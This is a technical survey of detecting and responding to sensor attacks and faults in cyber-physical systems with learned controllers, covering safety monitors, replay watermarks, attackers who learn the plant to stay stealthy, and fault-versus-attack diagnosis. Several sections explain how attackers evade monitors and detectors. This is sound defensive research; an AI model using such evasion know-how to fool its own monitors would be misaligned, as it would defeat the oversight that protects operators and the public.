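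The plant is a modelled mobile network with six cells in a ring, where a learned controller shifts traffic between neighbouring cells. The state is each cell's deviation from its target load, and a deviation of 1 is an overload. Six channels carry measurements derived from phones, which an attacker may control. Two more carry counters computed inside the base stations.

By the main theorem, a monitor that intervenes only once the state has left an inner safe region guarantees safety against q corrupted channels, without measurement noise, if and only if the plant is 2q-sparse observable. When this condition fails, the network can follow either of two trajectories with identical readings, one that stays in the safe region and one that ends in an overload. Even with more computing power, a perfect model or more training data, a monitor must respond to both in the same way, so it either interrupts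 a safe network or misses an unsafe one.

The theorem also requires that the learned controller can push the plant in the hidden direction. In the six-cell ring, a controller acting on only one or two cells could not do so.

Al-Eryani compared several monitors under one such attack:

| How the monitor decides | When it hands over control | Largest load deviation (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts one state that fits the readings, which the attacker can choose | Never | 52.9 |
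| Uses an ordinary least-squares estimate | Step 14 | 0.77 |
| Hands over as soon as the possible states disagree | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Hands over when any possible state is near the limit | Step 13 | 0.58 |

In the run where the monitor never handed over control, its estimate was 65 times too small when the network became unsafe. The monitor that considers every possible state avoids this, but an attacker who can move the plant in the hidden direction can force it to hand over control at any time, taking the learned controller out of use.

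A monitor doesn't always need to know the whole state. To prevent lane departures, for example, it needs to know how far the car is from the line but not how far it has travelled along the road. Al-Eryani proves that safety requires only a weaker condition: any difference in the state that is hidden by removing 2q channels must have no effect on the quantity that defines safety. In the network, using this condition raised the tolerable number of corrupted channels from one to two when safety depended on a single cell, and to three when it depended on the total load. The number stayed at one when safety depended on three of the six cells. In a test of 32 modelled networks, defining safety by total load raised the number in 78 percent.

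Trusted channels can help much more. With three base-station counters, the monitor can tolerate two corrupted channels if the attacker might control any of them. If the attacker can corrupt only the phone channels, the monitor can tolerate all six, because the three counters alone are enough to determine the state. With two counters, the limit is one corrupted channel in both cases. Trusting the counters therefore helps only once there are three of them, and a fourth does not increase that benefit.

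A trusted channel has to be outside the attacker's reach. Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that scores five software agents by how well their reports agree. The monitor lowered the score of one mistaken agent from 1.00 to 0.02. When the attack misled the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, even as the network became unsafe.

These numbers come from a simplified linear model, mostly of one small ring, and are not predictions for real networks. They also depend on how accurately the engineer knows the plant. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to 400 samples, an error of about 0.14 percent raised the calculated limit from one corrupted channel to three. In the fitted model, states counted as recoverable even when their effect on the readings was far too weak to measure. A limit is therefore meaningful only if it is given with the smallest effect the sensors can detect through the noise.

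### Watermarks against replay

When engineers cannot add a sensor, they can make the controller add a small random signal, called a *watermark*, to its commands and look for the signal's effect in the readings. Al-Eryani traces the method to the researchers Mo and Sinopoli, and it was originally meant to detect replay attacks.

The lane-keeping car shows why detecting a replay requires such a check. Its estimator predicts that each reading will be half the previous one. When a replay starts, the first residual is the difference between a recorded reading and a prediction based on a live one. From the second replayed reading on, the reading and the prediction both come from the recording, so the residuals are exactly the normal ones from when the recording was made.

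Now let the controller add a random movement dₖ with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to each command. It includes dₖ in its prediction, so the residuals stay normal while the sensor is healthy. During a replay, the readings contain the old watermark d′ₖ, while the prediction contains the new one:

rₖ₊₁ = r′ₖ₊₁ + d′ₖ − dₖ

Here r′ is the recorded residual. The variance rises from 0.04 to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.06 m², so the average chi-squared value for one residual rises from 1 to 1.5.

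This change is small and takes time to detect. With a false-alarm rate of one in 500, a chi-squared test on 100 residuals, collected over ten seconds of driving, detects the replay about 56 percent of the time. The controller can do better by using its record of the watermark. If it multiplies each residual by the dₖ that preceded it, the products average zero in normal driving and −0.01 m² during a replay. A test on 100 products detects the replay about 95 percent of the time, but the car may have left its lane by the end of those ten seconds.

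The watermark also makes the car drive less steadily, even when there is no attack.

| Watermark | Average chi-squared value during a replay | Normal variation in the car's position | Steps on which the car touches a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.18 m | 3 in a million |
| 0.05 m | 1.13 | 0.19 m | 9 in a million |
| 0.1 m | 1.5 | 0.22 m | 83 in a million |

A watermark does not expose a constant sensor bias, because a biased sensor still follows every movement of the car. More generally, Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in a linear plant, no added signal can expose an attack that is undetectable without it, because the signal changes the readings by the same amount with or without the attack. A watermark can expose replay only because replay is not a worst-case attack.

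The watermark must also be secret. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that an attacker who can read the commands can also read the watermark and include its effect in the false readings. But to do so convincingly, the attacker needs to know how the plant responds to commands.

### Attackers who must first learn the plant

Khojasteh and colleagues study an attacker who can read and replace every signal but does not know the plant's equation, xₖ₊₁ = axₖ + uₖ + wₖ. The attacker observes the plant for L steps, forms an estimate â of the unknown number a, and later sends the controller readings from a simulated plant. The controller knows the true a, so each residual contains an extra term:

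(â − a) × the previous false reading

Over a long test, this raises the variance of the residuals by (â − a)²/β, where 1/β is the average squared size of the false readings. If the detector tolerates a change in variance of up to δ, the attacker escapes detection when |â − a| is below √(δβ).

Longer observation gives a better estimate. Khojasteh and colleagues prove that an attacker who uses ordinary least squares has at least this chance of escaping a long test:

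1 − 2/(1 + δβ)^(L/2)

With δ = 0.1 and β = 1.1, the values in one of their examples, the guaranteed chance is about 30 percent after 20 steps of observation and 99 percent after 100. At ten steps a second, 100 steps would take ten seconds. In their simulations, an attacker who had observed eight steps escaped detection more often than one who replayed a 20-step recording.

A small error in the model can also take a long time to show. In *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti extend the analysis to any detection method. They show that the time to detection is roughly ln(1/ε) divided by the average evidence per reading, where a smaller ε means a more confident decision. The evidence per reading is

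(â − a)² × average squared false reading / (2 × noise variance)

In one version of the lane-keeping car, the sensor is exact, so gusts are the only noise, and the controller corrects half the measured offset at each step. If the attacker's model is wrong by 5 percent, each reading supplies only about 0.0016 units of evidence. For ε = 1/500, detection takes about 4,000 readings, or between six and seven minutes. It takes this long because the simulated readings show the car close to the centre of its lane, where the model's error has little effect on them.

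The controller can speed up detection by moving the car more. If it adds a random movement of 0.1 m to each command, the false readings have to vary more, and detection takes half as long. Unlike an ordinary watermark, this works even if the attacker sees the added signal, because the evidence comes from the error in the attacker's model. Rangi and colleagues derive a minimum for the energy the controller must put into its commands to guarantee detection, but no amount is enough if the attacker has learned the plant perfectly.

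In the mobile-network model, the attacker also depends on an accurate model to stay hidden. Al-Eryani found that the attack left a detectable trace in 92 percent of trials when the attacker's model was wrong by 1 percent, and in 76 percent when it was wrong by 0.5 percent.

The defender can also try to make the plant harder to learn. Khojasteh and colleagues added random signals to the commands while the attacker was observing, and the attacker's success rate fell for any given observation time. But with some learning methods, a strong added signal helps the attacker learn faster, because it makes the plant's response easier to distinguish from natural disturbances.

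## When can a system tell a fault from an attack?

An ageing position sensor and a patient spoofer can give the lane-keeping car exactly the same drifting readings. Under Bayes' rule, data change the odds of an attack only if they are more likely under one cause than the other. These readings are equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however much data of this kind the car collects. A more sophisticated detection rule doesn't help, because if it labels 90 percent of such attacks as attacks, it also labels 90 percent of the matching faults as attacks.

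Suppose drift faults are 100 times as common as spoofing attacks. A detector that catches a drift shows that something is wrong, but without other evidence the odds are 100 to 1 that the cause is a fault. Now suppose the position sensor is a satellite receiver that logs sudden rises in signal strength, and that such a rise appears at the start of half of all spoofing attacks but only one in 1,000 drift faults. A logged rise is then 500 times as likely under an attack as under a fault, so the odds become 500 to 100, or 5 to 1, in favor of an attack.

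| Evidence | How much likelier under attack | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift in the readings | 1 time | 100 to 1 for a fault |
| Drift, and the log entry is present | 500 times | 5 to 1 for an attack |
| Drift, and the log entry is absent | 0.5 times | 200 to 1 for a fault |

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. If drift faults were 1,000 times as common as spoofing, the odds after seeing the same log entry would be 2 to 1 in favor of a fault. The conclusion also depends on the log being genuine, since an attacker who deletes the entry moves the engineer from the second row to the third. Two entries triggered by the same event should be counted only once, so multiplying 500 by 500 would badly overstate the case for an attack.

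To tell a fault from an attack, a system needs evidence that one produces more often than the other. That evidence may come from how the disturbance behaves, where it enters the control loop, or what the system's logs contain. An attacker who knows which difference the system relies on can try to remove it.

### Brief and lasting disturbances

Many sensor faults are brief. A satellite receiver loses its signal in a tunnel, or a wheel slips on snow, and a few seconds later the readings are correct again. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) treat these faults as a normal part of a sensor's operation and look for disturbances that last longer.

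One method describes each sensor with three numbers: an error limit ε, a window length w, and the number e of readings in any window of w readings that may be wrong by more than ε. If more than e readings in a window are wrong by more than ε, the method classifies the sensor as attacked.

The true value is unknown, so the method compares pairs of sensors that measure the same thing. If two readings differ by more than ε₁ + ε₂, at least one is wrong. If this happens more than e₁ + e₂ times in a window, at least one sensor has exceeded its allowance, and the method raises an alarm. If there are three sensors and at most one is attacked, the attacked sensor is the one that triggers an alarm with both of the others. The method raises no false alarms if the three numbers are right for every sensor.

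Park and colleagues tried this on an uncrewed ground vehicle that measures its speed ten times a second with a satellite receiver and two wheel encoders. They set limits on each sensor's errors using four minutes of driving at a steady 1 m/s on surfaces such as grass, asphalt and snow. In a five-second window of 50 readings, the limits allow the receiver to be wrong by more than 0.19 m/s up to nine times, and the left encoder by more than 0.195 m/s up to 11 times. These two sensors therefore trigger an alarm only if more than 20 of their paired readings in the window differ by over 0.385 m/s.

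They then took recordings of 17 other drives and altered one sensor's readings to imitate three attacks. The first added a constant 0.8 m/s, and the second added a random amount between 0 and 0.8 m/s. In the third, a "greedy" attacker read the other sensors before picking the false value that would create the most uncertainty about the vehicle's speed.

| Detector | False alarms | Constant error caught | Random error caught | Greedy attack caught |
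|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method, no allowance for brief faults | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Window of 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Window of 50 readings | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Window of 200 readings | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Detectors with longer windows ignored brief faults and still caught the simpler attacks. No detector did better than chance against the greedy attacker. But in simulations with 15 sensors, seven of them under attack, some of the detectors caught greedy attacks, probably because the false readings had to agree with more sensors.

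However, the method distinguishes brief disturbances from lasting ones, not faults from attacks. A permanently damaged sensor also exceeds its allowance, so by definition the method labels it as attacked. The experiment did not include such a sensor. Suppose that of the 100 faults that occur for every attack, 95 are brief and five are lasting. Even if every attack lasts, a lasting disturbance is five times as likely to be a fault as an attack.

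An attacker can also keep the false readings brief. The allowance limits how many readings may be wrong, but not how wrong each one may be. In the lane-keeping car, a single false reading of 4 m makes the controller move the car 1 m to the left, over the line.

For this reason, Park and colleagues add a second safeguard that does not try to identify the cause. It combines the sensors' recent readings into a range of possible speeds, which must contain the true speed if every sensor stays within its allowance. With a window of 50 readings, the range was 0.40 to 0.54 m/s wide on average, depending on how much the vehicle's speed could vary by itself. A brief attack can widen the range, but the range will still contain the true speed.

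### Separating a replay from a biased sensor

A constant sensor bias and a replay introduce errors that may change differently over time. Let a(t) be the gap between the reading the controller receives and the reading a healthy sensor would give. For a constant bias, a(t) never changes. For a replay, Zhang and colleagues derive

a(t) = C e^(A(t − T)) θ

where T is the moment at which a detector raises the alarm, and θ is the difference at that moment between the recorded state of the plant and its real state. Here A describes the plant in continuous time.

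The formula follows from what the controller does during a replay. It responds to old readings, so it repeats its old commands. The plant then receives the same commands as it did during the recording, and its state differs from the recorded one only because it started from a different state. That difference changes over time as the plant's state would if it received no commands.

The method starts after another detector raises an alarm. It runs two estimators side by side, one that assumes a bias and one that assumes a replay. Each estimates the size of its own kind of false signal and subtracts the effect. Zhang and colleagues call this subtracted signal a watermark, though the software only computes it and never sends it to the plant. If too much remains after the subtraction, the method rules out that explanation. If it can rule out neither, it gives no label, which should also happen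 after a false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated plant with three states and two sensors. In one run, constant errors of 12 and 13 appeared on the two sensors. In the other, an attacker replayed 49.5 seconds of recorded readings. The method ruled out the wrong explanation both times. The simulation had no noise or other disturbances, which they leave to future work, and the method assumes that a fault and a replay do not overlap.

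It also needs a plant in which a replay and a bias produce different false signals, and the lane-keeping car does not meet this requirement. Without commands or gusts, the car stays at the same distance from the centre. The gap during a replay is then constant, like a bias, and the two estimators fit the readings equally well. The simulated plant has a similar weakness, because an offset in its first state also persists when nothing acts on the plant. A moderate bias on the first sensor alone would therefore be mistaken for a replay.

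For the car, an ordinary watermark in the commands works better because it detects a replay but not a biased sensor. However, it shows only whether the readings are live. A frozen sensor or a data logger that accidentally resends old messages would also fail the test. An attacker who adds a slow offset to live readings would pass it, and the system would classify the offset as an ordinary sensor fault.

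### Comparing the two ends of the link

If the controller sits at a distance from the plant, messages can change on the way. *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* derives what this does to the data at each end. The control station has the commands it sent and the readings that arrived. In these data, faults and attacks both show up only through the residual, as a single difference:

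residual at the controller = contribution of faults and noise − contribution of attacks

A residual of 0.3 m could come from a fault, an attack or both. An attack can even cancel a fault's contribution and return the residual to normal. No analysis of the controller's data can recover the two contributions from their combined effect without other information about one of them.

At the plant, one can measure the commands as they arrive and the sensor readings before they are sent. Faults still affect the usual residual there, but attacks on the messages affect a separate *input residual*, which compares the command that arrived with the one the controller should have sent. In the paper's terms, a fault is equivalent in its effect to a change in the plant, and an attack on the messages to a change in the controller.

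Xue and colleagues turn this into a practical test. They keep the usual residual detector at the controller and run a copy of the controller beside the plant. The copy receives the sensor's readings directly, computes its own command and compares it with the command that arrives.

| Alarm at the controller | Alarm at the plant | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Normal |
| Yes | No | Fault |
| No | Yes | Stealthy attack |
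| Yes | Yes | Fault and attack |

Suppose someone controls the lane-keeping car remotely in this way, and an intruder on the link slowly adds 1 m to the readings. The controller's residuals stay close to normal, as they do for any slow drift, but the copy beside the car still receives the true readings. Once the false offset reaches 1 m, each command arriving over the link is 0.25 m further left than the copy's. If the link is otherwise exact, the mismatch is obvious long before the offset reaches 1 m, because sensor noise affects both commands equally and cancels out.

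If the sensor is loose, the copy and the controller receive the same false reading and compute the same command. The plant-side detector correctly raises no alarm, because there is no attack. But it also raises no alarm if someone spoofs the sensor from outside, and then the diagnosis is wrong.

Xue and colleagues simulated an uncrewed aircraft with one detector on the plant side and another on the controller side. A covert attack, which alters commands and readings together, triggered only the plant-side detector. A fault in the plant triggered only the controller-side detector, and the two together triggered both. A fault combined with a replay attack triggered only the plant-side detector, because the old readings hid the fault. An operator would correctly conclude that there was an attack but would miss the fault. The simulation did not include a faulty sensor.

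The table also fails when an intruder changes the messages clumsily. A sudden 1 m jump, for example, sets off both alarms, so the operator would look for a fault that does not exist.

The copy must also receive the controller's target. If the control station tells the car to change lanes, a copy without this instruction will flag the new commands as an attack. Xue and colleagues therefore limit the method to systems whose target is zero or follows a fixed pattern. Their analysis covers linear controllers, but they suggest learned models where an exact copy is impractical.

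The protection is strong against an attacker on the link. Xue and colleagues show that, without noise, no signal added to the commands and readings can evade both detectors at once. The attacker's best response is to spoof the sensor or take over the computer beside the plant instead.

### Comparing logs with measurements

Logs can add evidence that the readings do not contain. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis* (Ahsan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small sources of electricity. It compares three records of the same value: the field measurement, the network packet that carried it and the log of the program that used it.

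If the packet differs from the field measurement, the value changed on the network. If the program's log differs from the packet, the value changed inside the software. If all three agree but the value is abnormal, the physical equipment is the likely cause. The method identifies abnormal values by comparing them with a histogram of past normal values.

An attacker may also corrupt a later calculation, after the program has read the correct value. To detect this, the method builds a *dependency graph*, which shows how variables in the program affect each other. The method starts from the measurement named in the incident report, traces back to where the data entered the program, and then traces forward to the program's message to the equipment. In the worked example, the graph had 57 nodes, which an automatic step reduced to 41. A security analyst selects the paths that matter for the incident,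 and software then checks whether each variable on those paths changed as expected from its inputs.

Ahsan and colleagues present five cases:

| Case | True cause | What the records contain | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fault | The same value, 1,972,302, in all three records, outside the normal range | Fault |
| 2 | False data injected on the network | 1,156,740 in the field, 1,430,308 in the packet and the log | False data |
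| 3 | Corrupted program memory | Normal values in all three records, then an unexpected result for reactive power | Corrupted memory |
| 4 | Corrupted program memory | Matching but slightly unusual values, then an unexpected result for active power | Corrupted memory |
| 5 | Fault | 1,972,302 in the field, 1,896,739 in the packet and the log | False data (wrong) |

In the fourth case, the three records agree on a slightly unusual value, which by itself might suggest a fault. The graph is useful here because it shows that a later calculation does not follow from its inputs.

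In the fifth case, the equipment has the same fault as in the first, but an attacker also lowers the value in the packet by about 4 percent. The records no longer match, so the analyst blames false data and misses the fault that caused the failure. The analyst is partly right, because someone did tamper with the packet, but the change was too small to matter much on its own. The attacker used the diagnostic method to hide the fault.

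These cases illustrate the method, in which the analyst makes the final decision, but do not measure its accuracy. Ahsan and colleagues used a real, public control program but made up the event sequences. They report no error rate and plan a larger benchmark with an industry partner. They expect missing log entries and noisy measurements to cause some errors. Small differences between clocks should matter less, because the method uses only the order of events.

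The lane-keeping car shows how much location and records can help with a diagnosis. Suppose the controller receives readings that are 1 m too far to the right, and the error lasts for minutes.

| Cause | Controller copy beside the car | Sensor record and message |
|---|---|---|
| Loose sensor mounting (fault) | Commands match | Match |
| Spoofed position (attack) | Commands match | Match |
| Gateway that adds an offset by mistake (fault) | Commands differ | Differ |
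| Intruder on the link (attack) | Commands differ | Differ |

Both methods show whether the error arose at the sensor or on the link, so a technician knows where to look. Neither distinguishes a fault from an attack at the same place. That requires evidence of the attack itself, such as a receiver's record of a stronger signal or an unexplained login.

### Trained classifiers

Engineers can train a classifier to learn the differences between faults and attacks from labelled examples, instead of choosing one difference in advance. Ahsan and colleagues describe several such classifiers for power systems, including a neural network trained on past outage data from protective relays and fault indicators. They criticise this approach because real incidents are rare, some classes often have far more examples than others, and the results are hard to explain.

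Overall accuracy is misleading when faults far outnumber attacks. If there are 10,000 faults for every 100 attacks, a program that labels every event a fault is right 99 percent of the time. A classifier that labels 95 percent of each class correctly would label 95 of the attacks as attacks, but also 500 of the faults, so an event it labels an attack is still about five times as likely to be a fault.

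Published error rates can be higher than that. Aljumaily and colleagues report error rates of 14 percent for attacks and 16 percent for faults in their simulated oil wells. At those rates, an "attack" label is at most 86/16, or about 5.4, times as likely under an attack as under a fault. If faults were 100 times as common as attacks, the odds would be roughly 19 to 1 that an event labeled "attack" was a fault.

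Some classifiers are also overconfident. Werth tried naive Bayes, which multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the clues as if they were independent, on his simulated control loop. If one failing router both delays messages and makes the plant stray from its target, the classifier counts the same fault twice.

A more basic difficulty is that the attacks in the training data are scripted. A classifier trained on the oil-well simulation, for example, can learn that attacks often hit several sensors at once, but a real attacker can disturb one sensor at a time.

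If an attacker copies a fault exactly, the classifier treats the copy like the fault. The classifier that caught 95 of 100 scripted attacks would catch only five of 100 perfect copies, because it wrongly flags 5 percent of real faults. Retraining it on the copies would not help, since any rule that flags more of them also flags more real faults. In much the same way, the greedy attacker in the vehicle tests by Park and colleagues defeated a detector that had no trained classifier.

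High accuracy on scripted attacks is therefore good evidence only that a detector will catch attackers who behave like the script. How much effectiveness an attack loses by imitating a fault depends on the system. In the lane-keeping car it loses little, because an imitated drift takes the car over the line just as a real one does.

The attacker may still reveal something through timing. Suppose a truck is alongside the car 5 percent of the time, and the attacker always waits for one before starting the drift. An attack is then 20 times as likely as a fault to begin beside a truck, so a drift that begins there lowers the odds in favor of a fault from 100:1 to 5:1. If the same cause produces a second drift beside another truck, the combined factor is 400, and the odds become 4:1 in favor of an attack. The attacker can avoid this by starting at random moments, but then 19 out of 20 attacks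 begin with no truck alongside.

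## What should a system do when it does not know the cause?

For the lane-keeping car, an attack became more likely than a fault only after two drifts beside a truck. A single drift takes the car over the line in about 4.7 seconds, and a sudden 1 m jump does so in 0.6 seconds, so the car has to respond while both causes are still possible. Plant operators usually have more time, but a wrong guess about the cause can lead to a needless shutdown or leave an intruder in the system.

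### What a wrong label costs

Ahmed, Prakash and Zhou (2020), in *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS*, interviewed 19 people who work with industrial control systems. The interviewees included researchers at test beds for water and electric power, security experts, and engineers from steel and water plants. Eighteen said they had no method for separating faults from attacks, or had never come across a reasonably reliable one.

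Plant staff respond very differently to a suspected attack and a suspected fault. If they believe they are under attack, they may shut the plant down for hours. If they believe a part is wearing out, they schedule maintenance and keep the process running. For a serious fault, they fit spare parts or switch to a duplicate process line. Mistaking a fault for an attack can therefore stop a whole plant. If staff mistake an attack for a fault, the incident goes to a maintenance team, and one participant pointed out that nobody may carry out a forensic investigation.

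The interview sample is small and drawn partly from research laboratories. Ahmed and colleagues present their work as an opinion paper and give no figures for how often either mistake happens or how serious its consequences are.

Whether to shut down at every alarm is a hard choice because it depends on how much more common faults are than attacks. Suppose a needless shutdown costs $100,000, and treating an attack as a routine fault costs $5 million. If faults are 100 times as common as attacks, shutting down at every alarm wastes $10 million for each $5 million loss it prevents. The two costs balance when faults are 50 times as common, and few plant operators know their ratio precisely enough to tell 50 from 100.

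### Incidents that people first misread

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Australia, stopped when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. Staff first looked for problems in the newly installed equipment. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes how an engineer traced false messages to a sender that used the address of pumping station 14. He inspected the real station, found nothing wrong and gave it a new address, so any later message from the old address had to be false. The attacker, a former employee of the company that installed the system, released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage.

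Stuxnet is often cited as another attack that operators mistook for a fault. The evidence for what the Iranian operators believed is weaker, because it comes largely from unnamed officials quoted in the press.

The opposite mistake happened in Illinois in November 2011. After a water pump burned out, a state intelligence centre reported a cyber intrusion, partly because the control system's log showed a login from Russia. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, reported later that month that it and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion. According to press reports, the login was genuine but unrelated to the pump failure, and came from a contractor who had been on holiday in Russia five months earlier.

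Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, and a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage the next day. In June, the Spanish government's investigating committee reported that it had found no sign of a cyberattack and blamed a chain of excessive voltages. Its investigation took seven weeks, far longer than the final cascade, which lasted less than a minute.

None of these accounts attributes the incident to a learned controller, so they provide evidence about how people diagnose disturbances but little about how trained models behave during them.

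### Does the first response need a cause?

One position is that the first response should depend only on the danger. A car that is about to leave its lane needs the same correction whether its sensor is loose or spoofed. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with a monitor that tries to stop unsafe commands "regardless of their originating causes".

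Critics of this position answer that the cause matters immediately because it determines which backups still work. Imrell, Miotto and colleagues (2026) argue in *RobResilience* that traditional fault-tolerance methods assume known and limited kinds of failure, an assumption that does not hold when an attacker compromises several devices together. Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) note in *KnowSafe* that duplicate components can share the same vulnerability. If the lane-keeping car's backup is a second satellite receiver of the same model, one spoofer may deceive both.

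This is a good objection to a poorly chosen backup, but it doesn't mean the car must identify the cause within 0.6 seconds. Engineers can choose a different kind of backup in advance, such as a camera that measures the distance to the lane markings. If they design that backup to survive an attack, the car can also use it for a fault. Over a few seconds, the two positions therefore lead to much the same behaviour, provided the designers have already allowed for an attacker.

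Such a design costs more, and it can make the system overcautious if the protection is always active. In *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022) called their own earlier method overcautious because it controlled the plant as though it were constantly under attack. Their newer method switches to cautious control only when the plant approaches danger.

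The cause does matter during repair, which takes hours or days. Replacing a sensor solves the problem if the old one was loose, but a spoofer can deceive the new one just as easily. A technician who wipes and restarts a compromised computer may also destroy the logs that an investigator needs.

### Ignoring a sensor

*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines recovery as bringing the physical plant back to a target condition, such as parking a car on the shoulder. The survey found only 30 relevant papers published between 2014 and 2023. It divides their methods into *shallow recovery*, which keeps the same controller and corrects its inputs, and *deep recovery*, which switches to a controller built for recovery.

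The simplest shallow method is to ignore a suspect sensor or give it less weight. Suppose the lane-keeping car has two position sensors, and one suddenly reads 1 m further to the right than the other. If the controller averages them, its position estimate is wrong by 0.5 m whichever sensor is at fault, so the car settles 0.5 m off centre and is over the line about 2 percent of the time.

If the controller picks one sensor at random instead, it has an even chance of choosing the good one. But if it chooses the bad one, the car ends up 1 m off centre and is over the line 79 percent of the time. Averaging is therefore safer until other evidence shows which sensor is wrong. Averaging is no longer enough when the sensors disagree by more than 1.7 m, because the half of the error that remains is larger than the car's 0.85 m margin.

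The controller has to identify which sensor is wrong. Whether the cause is a fault or an attack matters only if it changes how much the controller should rely on the remaining sensor.

### Rolling back to trusted data

When no good sensor remains, the computer can discard the suspect readings and work out the present state from older ones:

1. It stores recent readings, commands and state estimates.
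2. When an alarm sounds, it goes back to the last estimate from before the disturbance began.
3. It applies each later command to a model of the plant to calculate where the plant should be now.

For the lane-keeping car, this means adding up the sideways movements it has commanded since the last trusted reading. The calculation leaves out the gusts, so the variance of the estimate starts at 0.01 m² and grows by the same amount at each step.

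| Time since the last trusted reading | Typical error of the estimate | Chance that the car is over a line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0.24 m | 0.05% |
| 1 second | 0.33 m | 1% |
| 2 seconds | 0.46 m | 6% |
| 8.4 seconds | 0.92 m | 36% |

The last column assumes that the controller keeps the estimated position at the centre of the lane. Rolling back works well after a sudden jump, which a detector can catch within a step or two, but badly after a slow drift. In the earlier example, CUSUM took 8.4 seconds on average to detect the drift, and by then the estimate from the last good reading was too uncertain to keep the car in its lane. The computer may also misjudge when the drift began and roll back to an estimate that already contains part of the error.

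### Switching to another controller

Deep recovery uses the corrected estimate to steer the plant back. After a sudden 1 m bias, the lane-keeping car is about 0.9 m left of centre within 0.6 seconds. A recovery controller can calculate this offset from the stored commands and move the car back to the right, but the table shows that within a second or two it must either get a trustworthy reading or stop the car.

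Runtime assurance gives a learned controller the same kind of protection by pairing it with a monitor and a verified fallback. Zheng and colleagues call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. They also want learned components to report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful number. The monitor could then act without knowing the cause. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test this design.

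A verified fallback that uses the same false readings will still steer the car over the line. Al-Eryani showed that the monitor also needs enough uncorrupted sensors.

Garg and colleagues work out a switching rule for attacks on actuators. They describe the safe region by a function B(x), which is negative inside the region and zero at its edge. For the car, B could be x² − 0.85². The monitor estimates how fast the plant is approaching the edge and raises an alarm when

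(B(t) − B(t − τ)) / τ > γ(t) − ητ/2

The left side is the change in B over a short time τ. On the right, γ is the fastest allowed approach to the edge, and it decreases the longer the plant stays near the edge. The term ητ/2 allows for errors in estimating the rate. After an alarm, the system applies a safe control law to the actuators that the attacker cannot reach.

Garg and colleagues prove that a basic version of this detector catches every attack that could push the plant out of the safe region, and does so before the plant leaves it. The detector can raise false alarms, and by design it does not flag attacks too weak to cause danger. A failing motor that pushed the plant towards the edge of the safe region in the same way would also trigger it, although the paper presents it as an attack detector.

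The safe control law works only if the protected actuators are strong enough to counteract the compromised ones. The proof also assumes that the monitor has access to the plant's true state, which the lane-keeping car's single sensor cannot guarantee.

### Tests on an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and controls an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause a seizure or death, while too little lets glucose rise, which damages tissue over time. The body responds slowly, so a monitor has far more time to act than one in a car.

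Zhou and colleagues built their 2021 monitor from rules about which commands are unsafe in which patient conditions. For example, if glucose is above its target and rising, and the insulin still active in the body is low and falling, the controller must not reduce the dose. The monitor learns the exact limits for each patient from simulated runs that contain disturbances. When a command breaks a rule, the monitor stops the insulin or raises the dose, depending on which danger it predicts.

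They tested the monitor on 20 simulated patients, with 882 disturbances for each. The disturbances froze a value, set it to zero or to an extreme, or added an error. Without the monitor, about 34 percent of the runs in one simulator and 39 percent in the other became hazardous. They measured the delay in one simulator, where a hazard appeared about three hours after the disturbance on average, and the monitor gave about two hours' warning.

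It prevented 54 percent of the hazards and caused eight new ones through false alarms. With the same corrective actions, a decision tree that raised its alarms earlier prevented only 40 percent and caused 227 new hazards. Early warning was less useful when it came with many false alarms. The pump also limited what any monitor could achieve, because it can stop giving insulin but cannot remove insulin already in the body.

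*KnowSafe* added a more capable response. One neural network forecasts the patient's condition two hours ahead, and another gives a more accurate forecast for the next half hour. If either forecast enters the unsafe range, a planning program searches for a path back to normal glucose that stays within limits on how fast the body can change. A third network then calculates the insulin doses needed to follow that path.

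Zhou and colleagues reran 6,545 hazardous simulations with this system and several alternatives:

| Response system | Hazards prevented | Runs with dangerously low glucose (below 54 mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|
| *KnowSafe* | 92.8% | 0% |
| Learned controller that takes over when its commands differ from the original's | 85.4% | 0.6% |
| Neural networks and planning without medical constraints | 52.7% | 1.0% |
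| Fixed medical rules | 50.9% | 5.7% |
| Equations for the patient's body | 21.1% | 10.9% |

The learned controller in the second row took over in 96.9 percent of 11,095 runs that had not been hazardous and created a hazard in 21.3 percent of them, although it seems to do well in the table. It responded to unusual commands, many of which were harmless. *KnowSafe*, which responds to predicted danger, intervened in 5.4 percent of those runs and created no new hazards.

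In another test, the attacker knew how *KnowSafe* worked and paused whenever the next false value would have triggered a response. Glucose then stayed within the safe range in every run. Tying the alarm to danger helps because an attacker who avoids the alarm must also avoid the danger. The same tactic took glucose out of range in 5,026 runs protected by the patient equations, which looked only one step ahead.

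These results support a response that doesn't depend on the cause, but they can't show that the cause is irrelevant. Both studies used the same injected errors to represent both accidents and attacks, so the two causes had the same effects by design. Each disturbance also happened only once per run, which excludes an attacker who attacks again. Both studies assume that nobody can tamper with the safety system and, in their main tests, that it receives correct sensor readings.

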